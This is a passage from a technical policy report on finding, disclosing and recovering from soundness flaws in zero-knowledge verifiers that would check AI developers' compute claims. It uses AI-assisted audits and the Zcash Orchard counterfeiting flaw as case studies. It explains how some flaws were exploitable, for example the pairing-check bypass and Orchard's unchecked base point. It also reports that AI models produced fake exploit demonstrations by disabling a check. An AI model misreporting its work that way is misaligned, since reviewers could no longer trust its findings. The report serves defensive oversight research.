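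New code brings new flaws, so frequent improvements to the verifier could undo the work of the people who search it for flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) assumes that AI multiplies by k the yearly rate λ at which people find each hidden flaw. If programmers add η new flaws a year, the average number of hidden flaws settles at η/(kλ). With one new flaw a year and λ = 6%, about 17 would remain hidden without AI. If AI made the search 27 times faster, the average would fall to 0.6. If programmers stopped adding code, it would eventually fall to zero. Real software has not reached that point, and public records do not yet show old flaws running out.

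Protecting people who report flaws could achieve more than placing a duty on their employers. In the earlier example of 20 insiders, if protection raised each person's yearly chance of exposing the fraud from 1% to 5%, the chance of exposure in the first year would rise from 18% to 64%. The value of keeping the $100 million flaw would fall from about $320 million to $88 million. An insider can also say who used the flaw, which an outsider who rediscovers it usually can't. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to reports of breaches of the Act. But an employer that has found a flaw in a verifier and not yet used it may not have breached the Act, so the protection should explicitly cover secret flaws. Even this protection would do little for someone in an intelligence service, who might face prosecution for revealing state secrets.

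Larger bounties won't persuade a state or a developer to report a flaw it values at $909 million. They could still raise L by attracting independent researchers who have no use for a false proof. A state could outbid the bounty, and Herr and colleagues observe that malicious buyers almost always offer more than the software's maker, but not every researcher would sell to them.

Bounty programs are also struggling with the volume of AI-assisted reports. Forescout reports that HackerOne, a company that runs such programs, paused some of its bounties as AI expanded the search for flaws. Unlike most software maintainers, those who maintain a verifier could reject worthless reports automatically, by publishing a statement known to be false and paying only for a proof of it that the verifier accepts. The cost of repairs would remain, and Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on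 reviewing and fixing flaws than on finding more.

Penalties for using a known flaw address the developer's incentives most directly. If the developer has a chance h per year of getting caught and would then pay F, cheating pays only when

v > b(r + L) + qw + hF

With the earlier figures, v is $100 million and qw is $10 million, so a fine of $300 million deters the developer only if h is at least 30%. If every rediscovery also exposed past cheating, h would equal L, and faster rediscovery could greatly reduce the fine needed, from $1.5 billion when L is 6% a year to about $56 million when it is 1.6 a year. To expose past cheating, investigators must establish who used the flaw, as well as that it existed.

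The penalty should apply to exploiting a flaw, since punishing developers for finding flaws would discourage them from looking. Between states, there may be no court to impose it. The injured state could leave the treaty or impose sanctions, but if it still benefits from the other state's partial restraint, it may prefer to repair the verifier and stay in the treaty. If the other state expects this, the risk of getting caught will deter it less.

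## How verifiers could learn that a flaw exists

A prover that finds a soundness flaw usually has good reason to keep quiet, so the verifier has to learn of it some other way. It could find the flaw itself, or hear about it from an outside researcher, a rival state, an insider or an intelligence service.

The most convincing evidence of a flaw is a false proof that an unmodified copy of the verifier accepts. Chaliasos and Pham, of the security firm zkSecurity, asked AI models to demonstrate the flaws they reported. The models were very good at producing demonstrations that seemed to work even when the flaw wasn't real, for instance by disabling a check.

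### Searching with AI

Chaliasos and Pham's search of OpenVM, a zkVM, shows that the search method matters. Around March 2026, they scanned its code with the AI models Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, first using a simple prompt and then using instructions from zkSecurity's experts. They tried again when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 came out. The models confidently rated several findings as critical or high severity, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham think a zkVM is too interconnected for this approach, because agents that each read one folder can't detect when two parts are safe separately but unsafe together.

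They then ran zkao, the firm's own AI auditor, which passes knowledge about each part of the code between agents and compares the code with the academic papers behind it. After more than nine and a half hours, it returned many findings, including a critical flaw in a library for *pairings*, an operation on elliptic curves that many signatures and proofs depend on.

Checking a pairing equation in full is expensive inside a zkVM, so the library takes a shortcut. The program does the first part of the calculation and gets a number f. The prover supplies two more numbers, c and u, and the program checks that

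f × u = c^λ

where λ is a fixed exponent. This works only if u belongs to a certain smaller set of numbers, and the library never checked that it did. A prover with a false equation could choose c = 1 and u = 1/f, which makes both sides equal to 1. The repair requires three of the six components of u to be zero. The flaw would affect a regulator only if its own program used the library, for example to check signatures inside the zkVM.

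Human experts at zkSecurity did much of this work. They had written their own working methods into zkao. They picked out this finding on a quick pass through the results, confirmed that it was exploitable, worked out which projects it affected and reported it. They didn't have time to examine all the other findings in depth.

The AI's severity ratings are a poor guide to which of its bug reports to read first. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) lists seven confirmed bugs in a library from the internet company Cloudflare. The AI's rating matched Cloudflare's for two bugs, was higher for four, and was lower for one, which Cloudflare rated high.

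With more time, a verifier can prepare better tools. Trail of Bits reviewed parts of Miden, a new zkVM with its own low-level programming language, before its launch. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the firm spent the six months before the review having AI agents build what it needed:

- an extension that lets reviewers navigate the code in an ordinary editor;
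- a decompiler, which translates the code into something easier to read;
- an analysis engine, which looks for errors without running the code;
- a model of the zkVM in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

With these tools, the reviewers found that Miden's code did not check one of the values it received from the prover. A malicious prover could have used this flaw to forge signatures and steal account holders' money. The work in Lean also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness covering a large part of Miden's core library.

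In both OpenVM and Miden, the program used a value that it should have checked first, a flaw much like the missing digit rule in the toy example. The Miden review is probably the better model for a treaty, because states would choose a verifier well before they relied on it and could spend that time building tools.

### What it means when a search finds nothing

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide payments. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that on 29 May Hornby found a missing constraint in Orchard, one of Zcash's payment systems. The flaw would have let an attacker create counterfeit coins. Two further searches followed in June.

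Anthropic searched Zcash with its Mythos model and found no further serious flaws, according to MEXC's *Anthropic's Mythos audit finds no serious bugs in Zcash* (2026). Two consultants from zkSecurity spent a week on Orchard and the library beneath it, partly on a machine-checked model of the circuit. They found nothing that endangered the deployed system, but they found components that Orchard uses safely and another project might not. zkSecurity's *Audit of Zcash* (2026) warns that an area without findings may still have flaws. It excluded some components that Orchard doesn't use, and reports that one of them has serious soundness flaws.

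How reassuring such a result should be depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the code has a serious flaw, and d the chance that the search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there falls to

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Tests on known flaws give some idea of d. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of them. zkSecurity's AI auditor for circuits written in the language Circom found up to 66 of 70 known bugs when its users pointed it at the right circuit, and up to 40 of 56 when it had to search the full code, according to a summary published with the company's *Introducing zkvmBlast*.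 The last column of the table assumes that p was 50%.

| Search | Known flaws found (d) | Chance that a flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model tested by Yang and colleagues | 32.5% | 40% |
| Strongest model tested by Yang and colleagues | 78.1% | 18% |
| Circom auditor, full code | 71% | 22% |
| Circom auditor, right circuit | 94% | 5% |

These values of d are probably too high for a mature verifier, because such a test includes only flaws that somebody found, while any flaw still hidden in a mature verifier has survived every search so far. *Audits and Historical Issues* (Willems) lists four public audits from 2021 and 2022, all of which missed the Orchard flaw. If each audit had independently had a 50% chance of catching it, the chance of all four missing it would have been about 6%. One case doesn't prove that audits are weak, since the flaws they catch before launch get less attention,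 but a cheating prover could use only the flaws they miss.

A search that finds no flaw also goes out of date. *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem*, by the security firm Least Authority, describes a seven-week project that used Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 and confirmed 47 issues in Zcash's code. The firm delivered its final reports the day after Opus 4.8 came out, so it couldn't use the new model. Hornby found the Orchard flaw with Opus 4.8 that same day. Least Authority's public summary gives only the number of issues by severity, so outsiders can't tell whether the firm had also found the flaw. A regulator should repeat its own search whenever a stronger model appears.

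The verifier can also measure d for its own searchers by planting flaws and counting how many they find, a method mentioned in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020). Known flaws can be used in the same way. zkSecurity's tool zkvmBlast corrupts one step of a zkVM's execution and tests whether the verifier still accepts the proof. It detected a known soundness flaw in RISC Zero's zkVM. The absence of new soundness flaws from its published results is therefore some evidence that there are none, though one detection is a small sample.

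Random testing gives little assurance against a prover who wants to cheat, even when the estimated risk is low, because that prover doesn't choose inputs at random and needs only one that works. If a tester has run n random inputs, and f of the program's behaviors have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next random input reveals a new behavior is about f/n. With a million inputs and three such behaviors, the chance is about 3 in a million, which could reassure an ordinary user. *STADS* (2018) uses this estimate to put an upper bound on the chance that an error remains within the range of inputs a testing tool can generate. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the chance that a user will run into an undiscovered defect.

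### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between Anthropic's two searches of open-source code gave a rough estimate of how many flaws both had missed. Biologists count fish the same way. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that people have also used this method to estimate the number of faults in software.

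Suppose one team finds 12 flaws in a verifier, another team finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it found half of all the flaws, its 10 must be half of 20. As a formula, with n₁ and n₂ for the two teams' totals and m for the number they share:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about 4 remain.

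This estimate is fragile because the numbers are small. If one of the 6 matches is actually two different flaws, the estimate rises to 12 × 10 / 5 = 24 flaws, of which 7 remain undiscovered. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) points out that it is often unclear whether two crashes in random testing come from the same flaw.

The same paper's more serious objection is that the method assumes independent searches. The second team must be as likely to find a flaw the first team missed as one the first team found. Teams that use similar AI models will tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

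For example, suppose the verifier has 40 flaws. Each team has a 90% chance of finding each of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 30 hard ones. On average, each team finds 12 flaws, 9 easy and 3 hard, and the two teams have 10 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.1² = 8.4 in common. The formula gives a total of 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17 flaws. Together the teams have found between 15 and 16, so the estimate is that one or two remain, when the true number remaining is about 24.

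For two equally good teams that find the same flaws easy or hard, the estimate comes out at about

N / (1 + v)

where v is the variance of the chance of finding a flaw, divided by the square of the average chance. It is correct only if all flaws are equally hard to find. In the example v is 1.33, so the estimate is less than half of the true number.

AI models miss many of the same flaws. In the test by Yang and colleagues, each of the four best models found about three in four. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed about one flaw in 265. In fact, all eight models in the test missed the same 23. *HoF-Bench* found similar results. If its ten models had succeeded and failed independently, we would expect them all to miss less than one of the 95 flaws, and all to find less than one. When the models had background notes on the code, all ten missed 11 flaws and all ten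 found 21.

Using different models still helps find flaws. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the best model found 60% of the security flaws that all the models found together, and 14% were found by only one model. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more mistakes if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Better models may therefore find more flaws but make the overlap estimate less reliable.

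The duplicate reports that Linux's maintainers receive are an example of the effect. Torvalds blamed them on "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Someone who applied the formula to those reports could easily conclude that few flaws were left.

The June searches of Zcash may have had a similar problem. Shielded Labs, which had hired Hornby, also commissioned the Mythos search and supplied its prompts. If those prompts reflected the same ideas about where to look, the Mythos search was less independent than the use of a different model would suggest.

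Under a treaty, the two teams might belong to rival states, and withheld findings would add another error. Suppose the first team found 12 flaws but reports only 10, withholding two that it thinks the other side missed. The estimate then falls from 20 to 10 × 10 / 6, or about 17. These are the flaws a state most wants to hide, and hiding them makes the verifier look safer. The parties should treat the estimate as a minimum and look for flaws by methods that fail in different ways, such as AI models from several developers, corrupted executions and human review.

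### What other people could show

Outside researchers bring methods that the verifier's own staff may lack. For example, LambdaClass' *Responsible disclosure of an exploit in Succinct's SP1 zkVM* describes an attack that combined two separate flaws. Several outside firms worked on it together. A reviewer who judged each flaw separately might have underestimated both.

A rival state can choose to disclose the same kind of demonstration. The inspectorate then doesn't have to trust the rival's motives, but it should not assume the rival has disclosed everything it knows. A rival that merely asserts that a flaw exists may be trying to discredit a treaty it wants to leave.

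An engineer who has seen colleagues forge a proof might be unable to reproduce the forgery but could say which part of the system they exploited. Even a tip this vague can help verifiers find the flaw by narrowing their search. The Circom auditor found 71% of known bugs in full codebases and 94% when pointed at the right circuit.

Intelligence may be the hardest evidence to use. A state might learn from an intercepted message that a rival can forge proofs, but not how, and could lose its source by making the message public. It could instead use the message to guide its own search for the flaw, then present the false proof it produces as ordinary research. If the search fails, the state can't prove its suspicion and would have to press for a general review of the verifier or rely on other checks.

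### Between the report and the repair

When a researcher reports a flaw to a software company, the company tries to repair it before attackers find out. A treaty inspectorate works for its member states, all of which are provers. Suppose ten states have staff who see such reports, and each state's staff independently has a 20% chance of telling their government about a given flaw. The chance that at least one government learns of it is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. That government could then forge proofs until the flaw was repaired, and the repair might take months.

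When Zcash's developers faced a similar problem, they first released an update that made the network reject every Orchard transaction, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54496*, and explained why only later. The repaired circuit took effect on 3 June, five days after Hornby discovered the flaw, and BlockSec dates the public disclosure to 4 June. Large mining pools, which run much of the network, had helped coordinate the response, so some outsiders had to know early.

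An inspectorate could likewise stop accepting proofs as soon as it received a credible report. Developers and states would keep publishing commitments and recording network traffic during the pause, then prove their claims with the repaired system. If they could also stop keeping records, a state that wanted to hide a 52-day training run could keep a minor flaw secret and report it on the first day of the run.

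The person who reports the flaw may not have to reveal where it is. If the system is truly zero knowledge, a false proof like the one in the toy example shows that some flaw exists but reveals little about which one. The inspectorate could stop the verifier on that evidence, and only the maintainers would need the details. This doesn't work for every flaw. In a forged SP1 proof, for example, anyone who looked would have seen the mismatched label.

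Every state would still learn from the stop that the verifier had a flaw, and some would start searching for it. They could not use the flaw against the stopped verifier, but a domestic regulator might be running the same code.

### Who could stop the verifier

Letting each state stop the verifier would be fast, but a state could use that power to escape checks. Waiting for a vote would be slow and would spread news of the flaw. RISC Zero's software offers a third option, an emergency stop that permanently disables a version of the verifier. According to RISC Zero's *Version Management Design*, a designated guardian can trigger the stop, and so can anyone who proves that a critical flaw exists. zkSecurity's *risc0 Solana contracts* describes a version of this stop that anyone can trigger with a proof for an all-zero program and result, which should be impossible to produce.

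A treaty could adopt both triggers. The automatic one needs no vote and no trust in the person who uses it, and a state can't misuse it while the verifier is sound. The guardian, perhaps a small technical office, would handle credible reports that don't include a false proof. Any stop it ordered could lapse after a few days unless the parties renewed it.

An emergency stop also has to disable every copy of a flawed verifier. Veridise's *RISC Zero Solana Verifier* (2025) found that users could still call a verifier directly after the emergency stop had disabled it. When RISC Zero repaired a missing constraint in 2025, it disabled the flawed version on its official service, but developers who used the software in their own programs had to upgrade, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-52484*. Under a treaty, a proof should therefore count only if the current official version of the verifier accepts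 it, regardless of the result from a state's own copy.

Releasing a repair can also reveal the flaw, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see which rule was missing. If states run different programs, the repairs for all of them have to be ready before the first is released. In April 2026, an outside researcher reported several flaws in Zcash that affected two programs with separate maintainers. According to *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated*, engineers at two organizations had to prepare the patches. Changing a constraint can also change the key that verifiers use to check proofs, as it did with Orchard, and then everyone has to switch together. The maintainers should be able to prepare an urgent repair on their own authority, but a single state's engineers should not be able to release one without review, since that would give them a good opportunity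 to plant another flaw.

### Whether to publish the code

Provers need the constraints to build their proofs, and under a treaty they would also have the verifier, because each state checks the others. Keeping the verifier's code secret would therefore mainly exclude outside researchers, who have the least to gain from a false proof and almost no chance of finding a flaw without the code.

A domestic regulator has a better case for some secrecy. If it keeps its verifier private, a developer can't test a forgery before submitting it, and a failed attempt might reveal that the developer tried to cheat. But customers and other governments couldn't check the proofs, and the regulator would have to find the verifier's flaws with its own staff. The regulator could instead publish the main verifier and keep a few additional checks private.

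The verifier's code can be public even if some reports of flaws stay private until the repair. Linux now requires people to publicly report flaws found with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. A treaty's verifier is different because the inspectorate can switch it off, so it makes sense to keep the details private for the short time a repair takes, with a deadline for publication so that the inspectorate can't suppress the report. The reporter could publish a fingerprint of the report on the day of submission and later reveal the text to prove when the inspectorate received it.

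## Whether a false proof leaves any trace

After repairing a soundness flaw, a verifier still has to decide whether to trust the proofs it accepted earlier, because a prover may have known of the flaw for years. The closest real case is the flaw in Orchard, the Zcash payment system, which went unnoticed during four years of use. Nobody has been able to establish whether anyone exploited it.

### How the Orchard flaw worked

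Orchard is a *shielded pool*, a part of Zcash in which payments are private. Each sum of money in the pool is a *note*, a hidden record of an amount and an address. To spend a note, its owner publishes a serial number calculated from the note and a secret key, along with a proof that the payment follows the rules. The network never learns which note the owner spent, so it prevents double spending by rejecting any serial number it has seen before. This works only if each note has exactly one serial number.

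The circuit therefore has to check that the owner used the right key. An address contains two points on an elliptic curve, and multiplying the first by the right key gives the second. In a simplified example that uses numbers modulo 101 instead of points, the address could be (5, 35). The right key is 7, because 7 × 5 = 35. A cheat who tries key 6 gets 30, and the proof fails.

The circuit did this multiplication in many small steps, according to BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026). One constraint made every step use the same first number, but none required that number to match the one in the address. A cheat could enter 90 instead of 5, and key 6 would pass because 6 × 90 = 540, which is 35 modulo 101. Each wrong key gives a new serial number, so the cheat could spend the same note repeatedly, with a different wrong key each time. The repair added a constraint that ties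 the first step's number to the address, and the existing constraint makes the other steps use the same number.

Hornby and the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote a complete exploit that created unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. Wilcox and colleagues write that the same exploit would have worked on the real network.

### When the repair took effect

Published accounts date the repair to 1, 2 or 3 June, and Wilcox and colleagues use two of these dates. The dates differ because of time zones and because the repair happened in two steps.

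Private coordination with mining companies and exchanges began on the evening of 31 May. According to Live Bitcoin News, a first attempt to switch Orchard off ran into trouble, and a second succeeded at block 3,363,426, at about 02:00 UTC on 2 June. That was still the evening of 1 June in the United States, and The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%* (2026) gives 1 June as the date of the fix. The corrected circuit took over 1,174 blocks later, at block 3,364,600, according to the release notes for the Zcash Foundation's *Zebra 5.0.0 (NU6.2)* (2026). Zcash adds a block about every 75 seconds, so Orchard reopened roughly a day after it was switched off, early on 3 June UTC and on the evening of 2 June in the United States.

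Mining companies and exchanges had to install the first update before anyone had fully explained it, and some asked to review the code to check the developers' integrity, according to The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* (2026).

### Why a forged proof looks like an honest one

A zero-knowledge proof hides any witness that satisfies its constraints. If a constraint is missing, some false witnesses satisfy the rest, and the proof hides those too. In the earlier example of a compute limit of 63, a proof built on the false digit 94 has the same format and length as an honest one, and its contents look equally random.

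An Orchard payment also includes a serial number, but a forged serial number looks as random as a real one. According to a security advisory in GitLab's database, nobody can detect such double spending on the blockchain. Wilcox and colleagues say there is "no definitive way to determine using only cryptography" whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

If cheating and honesty produce the same observations, then

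P(cheated | nothing seen) = P(cheated)

A regulator that thought there was a 10% chance that a developer had cheated should still think so after studying every old proof. This follows from setting d, the chance that a search would detect the problem, to zero in the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in the Orchard case, as several accounts state, but there would probably be none even if someone had.

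Some flaws do leave traces in the proofs, such as the mismatched label in a forged SP1 proof. A verifier that had saved its old proofs could run them through the repaired program, which would reject the forgeries and accept the honest ones. Proofs in the June design are about 200 kilobytes each, so they take little space to store. But this test doesn't work for a missing constraint, because the repair changes the verifiers' key and all the old proofs fail, including the honest ones. It doesn't work for the hashing error that Sheoran and Wik found either, because the repaired verifier would generate different questions.

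A false claim may also look suspicious in itself. The figures in Trail of Bits' forged proof were better than Google's on every measure, which might have led an expert to question them. But a developer hiding a large training run would more likely claim an ordinary figure, such as 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Cheating can also conflict with a record that someone else holds. The advisory describes a second way to exploit the Orchard flaw, by stealing existing coins. The thief would need private details of a victim's note, for instance from a key that shows incoming payments but can't spend them. The victim would eventually find the coins gone, though it might look as if someone had stolen the spending key. A false claim about compute has no victim who would notice such a loss.

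### Whether anyone had used it before

Wilcox and colleagues think earlier exploitation was unlikely because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw, Hornby is exceptionally skilled and had the newest AI tools, and the repair came quickly.

The long record of failed searches is good evidence that no ordinary thief found the flaw, since a thief would have had to do better than the specialists. It is weaker evidence that no state found it, since a state could search for years and tell nobody. If such a state found flaws at the 6% yearly rate used earlier, it would have had a 21% chance of finding this one within four years. If five such states searched independently, the chance that at least one found it would be 70%. The figures are illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion depends on who was searching.

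A lack of public reports is also weak evidence that nobody knows of a flaw. In an earlier case, reported by Fortune (2019), the Zcash company found another flaw that allowed unlimited counterfeiting. It told two other cryptocurrency projects, Komodo and Horizen, and planned to disclose the flaw publicly 90 days later. It did not tell a third project, Bitcoin Private, because the company's researchers saw no responsible way to do so. A small group therefore knew how to make counterfeit coins before the public knew of the flaw.

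Hornby found the flaw with Opus 4.8 only a day after the model's release, when the public had hardly had time to use it. This is a better reason to think that no outsider found the flaw before him. However, an AI developer can use its own models before they are released. Nothing suggests that Anthropic looked for this flaw, but a developer that wanted to cheat a regulator would routinely have this head start over outsiders.

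The fast repair matters least, because it limited the danger only from people who learned of the flaw after 29 May. Orchard had been running for almost four years by then, and the repair came about four days later.

The developers' judgment is reasonable for a cryptocurrency. A regulator or treaty body should be slower to accept the same argument, because the suspect would be one of the few parties with the ability and the motive to find such a flaw.

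The uncertainty also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Zcash's price fell from about $630 to $303 after the disclosure, although nobody had shown that any counterfeit coins existed. An honest developer or state would be in a similar position if a flaw in a treaty's verifier were disclosed, because it could no longer use its old proofs to show that it had complied.

### Counting coins at the exit

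Zcash has one check that doesn't depend on the proofs inside a pool. Payments within a pool are private, but the amounts that enter and leave it are public. The network keeps a running balance for each pool and rejects any withdrawal that would take the balance below zero. Zcash's developers call this rule the *turnstile*.

Suppose people have deposited 100 coins and a cheat has created 20 counterfeits inside the pool. If everyone tries to withdraw, the turnstile lets the first 100 coins out and blocks the last 20. The block shows that someone made counterfeits, but not who. The turnstile can't distinguish counterfeits from real coins, so a cheat who withdraws early succeeds, and the blocked coins belong to honest people. A reader raised this objection in a comment on the announcement by Wilcox and colleagues.

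The turnstile also reveals nothing if too few coins try to leave. Some owners lose their keys, and their coins stay in the pool for good:

| Genuine coins lost | Coins that try to leave | Withdrawn | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 110 | 100 | 10 |
| 25 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

In the last row, all 20 counterfeits have left the pool unnoticed. The public balance is 5, so it looks as if 5 coins were lost, when the true number is 25. The turnstile also detects nothing if the cheat never withdraws the counterfeits.

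A cheat could create any number of coins inside Orchard, but this rule prevented more coins from leaving than people had put in. That is why some accounts describe "unlimited" counterfeiting while Blockworks Advisory writes that the flaw could not inflate the total supply.

### What the migration to Ironwood has shown

While Orchard stayed open, counterfeits could have circulated inside it indefinitely. On 28 July 2026, Zcash's developers closed it to new payments and opened a replacement called Ironwood, which uses the corrected circuit and comes with a machine-checked proof of its design. Orchard's owners can now only take their coins out, through the turnstile. Even this costs some privacy, because the amount that crosses is public, as ZODL's *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* explains. (ZODL, the Zcash Open Development Lab, coordinated the emergency repair.)

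Before the upgrade, Wilcox distinguished between two claims that he thought people were confusing: that nobody ever created counterfeit coins, and that the current supply is sound, meaning that no more coins can circulate than should exist. He said Ironwood would establish the second from its first day, according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*. He is right, because the turnstile enforces the limit whether or not counterfeits exist. A regulator's question about a past training run is more like the first claim.

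The migration has shown very little about that claim. Orchard held about 3.66 million coins when it closed. About 40,000 moved on the first day, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026). By 30 July, about 410,000 were in Ironwood and about 3.29 million remained in Orchard, according to Galaxy Research. With that many coins still in Orchard, the turnstile would not yet have blocked anyone, even if the pool had contained a million counterfeits.

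The evidence should improve as the pool empties. The Block's *Zcash finalizes Ironwood upgrade plan, targets July activation* (2026) reports that Sean Bowe, a Zcash developer, expects the migration to eventually provide evidence that nobody made counterfeits. Galaxy Research goes further and says that if Orchard empties with no excess, this would prove that nobody used the flaw. But ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* says the pool will never empty, because some owners have probably lost their keys. Counterfeits could have taken the place of those lost coins, as in the last row of the table, and nobody knows how many coins are lost.

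Galaxy Research notes that any shortfall would fall on the last owners to leave, but that those who move early have fewer others to hide among. Some owners may therefore wait, so better evidence could take a long time to arrive.

### Proving old claims again

An AI developer can benefit from a false proof without withdrawing anything. The nearest equivalent to Zcash's turnstile is a count of chips and energy, which limits how much computation a prover could have hidden. A regulator also knows who made each claim, so it can demand a new proof once it has repaired the verifier. Zcash's developers couldn't ask Orchard's users to prove their past payments again because they didn't know who those users were.

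This works because the developer committed to its records before anyone found the flaw. In the toy example, a developer that used 70 units committed to records that add up to 70, then exploited the missing digit rule to prove that the total was at most 63. With the rule restored, it would need different records to prove the same claim, and it can't find any that match the old fingerprint. An honest developer with a total of 50 can make a new proof. Unlike the turnstile, this test identifies which prover can't support its claim.

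The developer has to keep the records, though. Storing the weights from all 100,000 steps would take the 81 petabytes mentioned earlier, or 0.81 terabytes a step, but the developer may be able to keep only the records for the audited steps and delete the rest. The verifier's seed determined those steps only after the developer had committed to the whole run, so the same sample is still a fair test.

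The table assumes storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. The audit in the second row is the mix described earlier of 10 full-step proofs and 10,600 smaller ones, each on a different step. To restart training from a saved point, the developer needs both the weights and the running averages that guide each update. With a common training method, these together take about 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.9 terabytes for each restart point.

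| Records kept | Storage | Cost per year | What the developer can prove again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for the 10 fully proved steps | 8 TB | $2,000 | Those 10 steps |
| Weights for all 10,610 audited steps | 8,600 TB | $2.1 million | The whole original audit |
| A restart point every 1,000 steps | 490 TB | $120,000 | Any step, after rerunning about 500 others |
| Weights for all 100,000 steps | 81,000 TB | $19 million | Any step |

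Restart points cost more than they seem to, because using one means rerunning steps. If the run cost $100 million, each step cost about $1,000, so rerunning 500 steps to reach the right one costs about $500,000. Keeping the audited steps is better for most purposes. Storing them costs $2.1 million a year, about 2% of the cost of the run, and the developer could reduce this by keeping only the parts of each step that the smaller proofs used. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that making the proofs again would cost about $326,000.

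Ten years of storage would be a heavier burden, and the hardware may not last that long. The developer has to rerun each audited step to recover the intermediate numbers, and a different type of GPU may round them differently. The developer would therefore have to keep some of its old chips or save the intermediate numbers as well.

Claims about which model is running are easier to prove again. The weights stay the same, so the company needs to keep only one copy of them and the text of the replies the regulator sampled. The 459 replies in the earlier example would take up very little storage. Customer privacy may matter more than storage, since the company would have to keep customers' conversations for as long as a regulator might ask about them.

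A new proof depends on the old commitments, so it is worthless if the flaw was in the hash function that made them. If the developer learned the seed early, the regulator would have to draw a new sample, because the original is no longer a fair test. The repaired verifier may have another flaw that the developer knows about. And if the developer committed to invented records and got them past the network taps, it can prove the false claim again.

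### When the prover says the records are gone

A developer that can't prove its claim again might have cheated, or it might just have lost some disks. Let p be the chance, before the request, that the developer cheated, and a the chance that an honest developer would have lost its records. If a cheat would always say that the records were gone, then

P(cheated | records gone) = p / (p + (1 − p)a)

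With p at 10%, the result depends heavily on a:

| Chance that an honest developer has lost its records (a) | Chance that this one cheated |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 5% | 69% |
| 1% | 92% |

If every prover deletes old training records, missing records are not evidence of cheating, just as a counterfeit coin goes undetected while it stays in Zcash's Orchard pool. If the rules require several copies in separate buildings, honest losses become rare, so a prover's claim to have lost its records becomes strong evidence of cheating. Requiring provers to keep records is therefore useful even if some cheats would ignore the rule.

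Which records are missing also matters. Suppose a developer says that random disk failures destroyed 1% of its records. There is about a 10% chance that those include at least one of the 10 fully proved steps, so one missing step would not be surprising. Three missing steps would make the explanation hard to believe, because random failures would destroy three of the 10 only about once in 9,000 cases.

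A regulator could also check that the records exist before it needs them. Each year it could request a few dozen small pieces at random, along with the neighboring fingerprints that link each piece to a published root. If 5% of the pieces were missing, 59 requests would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing piece. The pieces would reveal almost nothing about the model. This check uses only hash functions, so a flaw in the constraints would not affect it. If a developer passed the check in March and reported losing all its records in April, a week after the regulator announced a flaw, the regulator would have reason to doubt that the loss was accidental.

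Even then, the regulator would have only a strong suspicion. A law can make losing the records an offense, with a penalty close to the one for a false claim, so that a cheat gains little by deleting them. States are unlikely to accept that rule from each other, but they could agree in advance that a claim without records counts as unproven, and that the other side may then inspect the data center or suspend its own obligations until the matter is settled.

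## What machine-checked verifiers settle and what they leave open

A prover can exploit a missing constraint without leaving a trace, so it is much better to know in advance that none is missing. Tests can't establish this, because they try only some of the possible witnesses. A mathematical proof can cover all of them, and software called a *proof assistant* can check that proof step by step. Most of the work described here uses a proof assistant called Lean, which the reviewers of Miden also used.

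StarkWare, a company that builds proof systems, warns readers not to confuse two meanings of "proof". A developer makes a new cryptographic proof for every claim, and the verifier accepts it with a tiny risk of error. A machine-checked proof is a logical argument about the verifier or its constraints, and the designers can write it before anyone uses the system.

### Proving that no rule is missing

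Take the compute limit of 63 from the toy example. The designers copy the constraints into Lean, which gives them a *model* of the circuit. They then write a *formal statement* of what the constraints should achieve:

For all values of F and b₀ to b₅ from 0 to 100, if every constraint holds modulo 101, then F ≤ 63.

These seven values have 101^7 combinations, about 10^14, but a short argument covers them all. The digit rule requires each b to be 0 or 1, so the sum b₀ + 2b₁ + … + 32b₅ is between 0 and 63. That sum must equal 63 − F modulo 101, so F must also be between 0 and 63.

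If the designers forgot the digit rule, the first step fails because the statement to be proved is false. F = 70 with a "digit" of 94 satisfies the remaining constraints. Anyone who attempts the proof will probably discover that the rule is missing.

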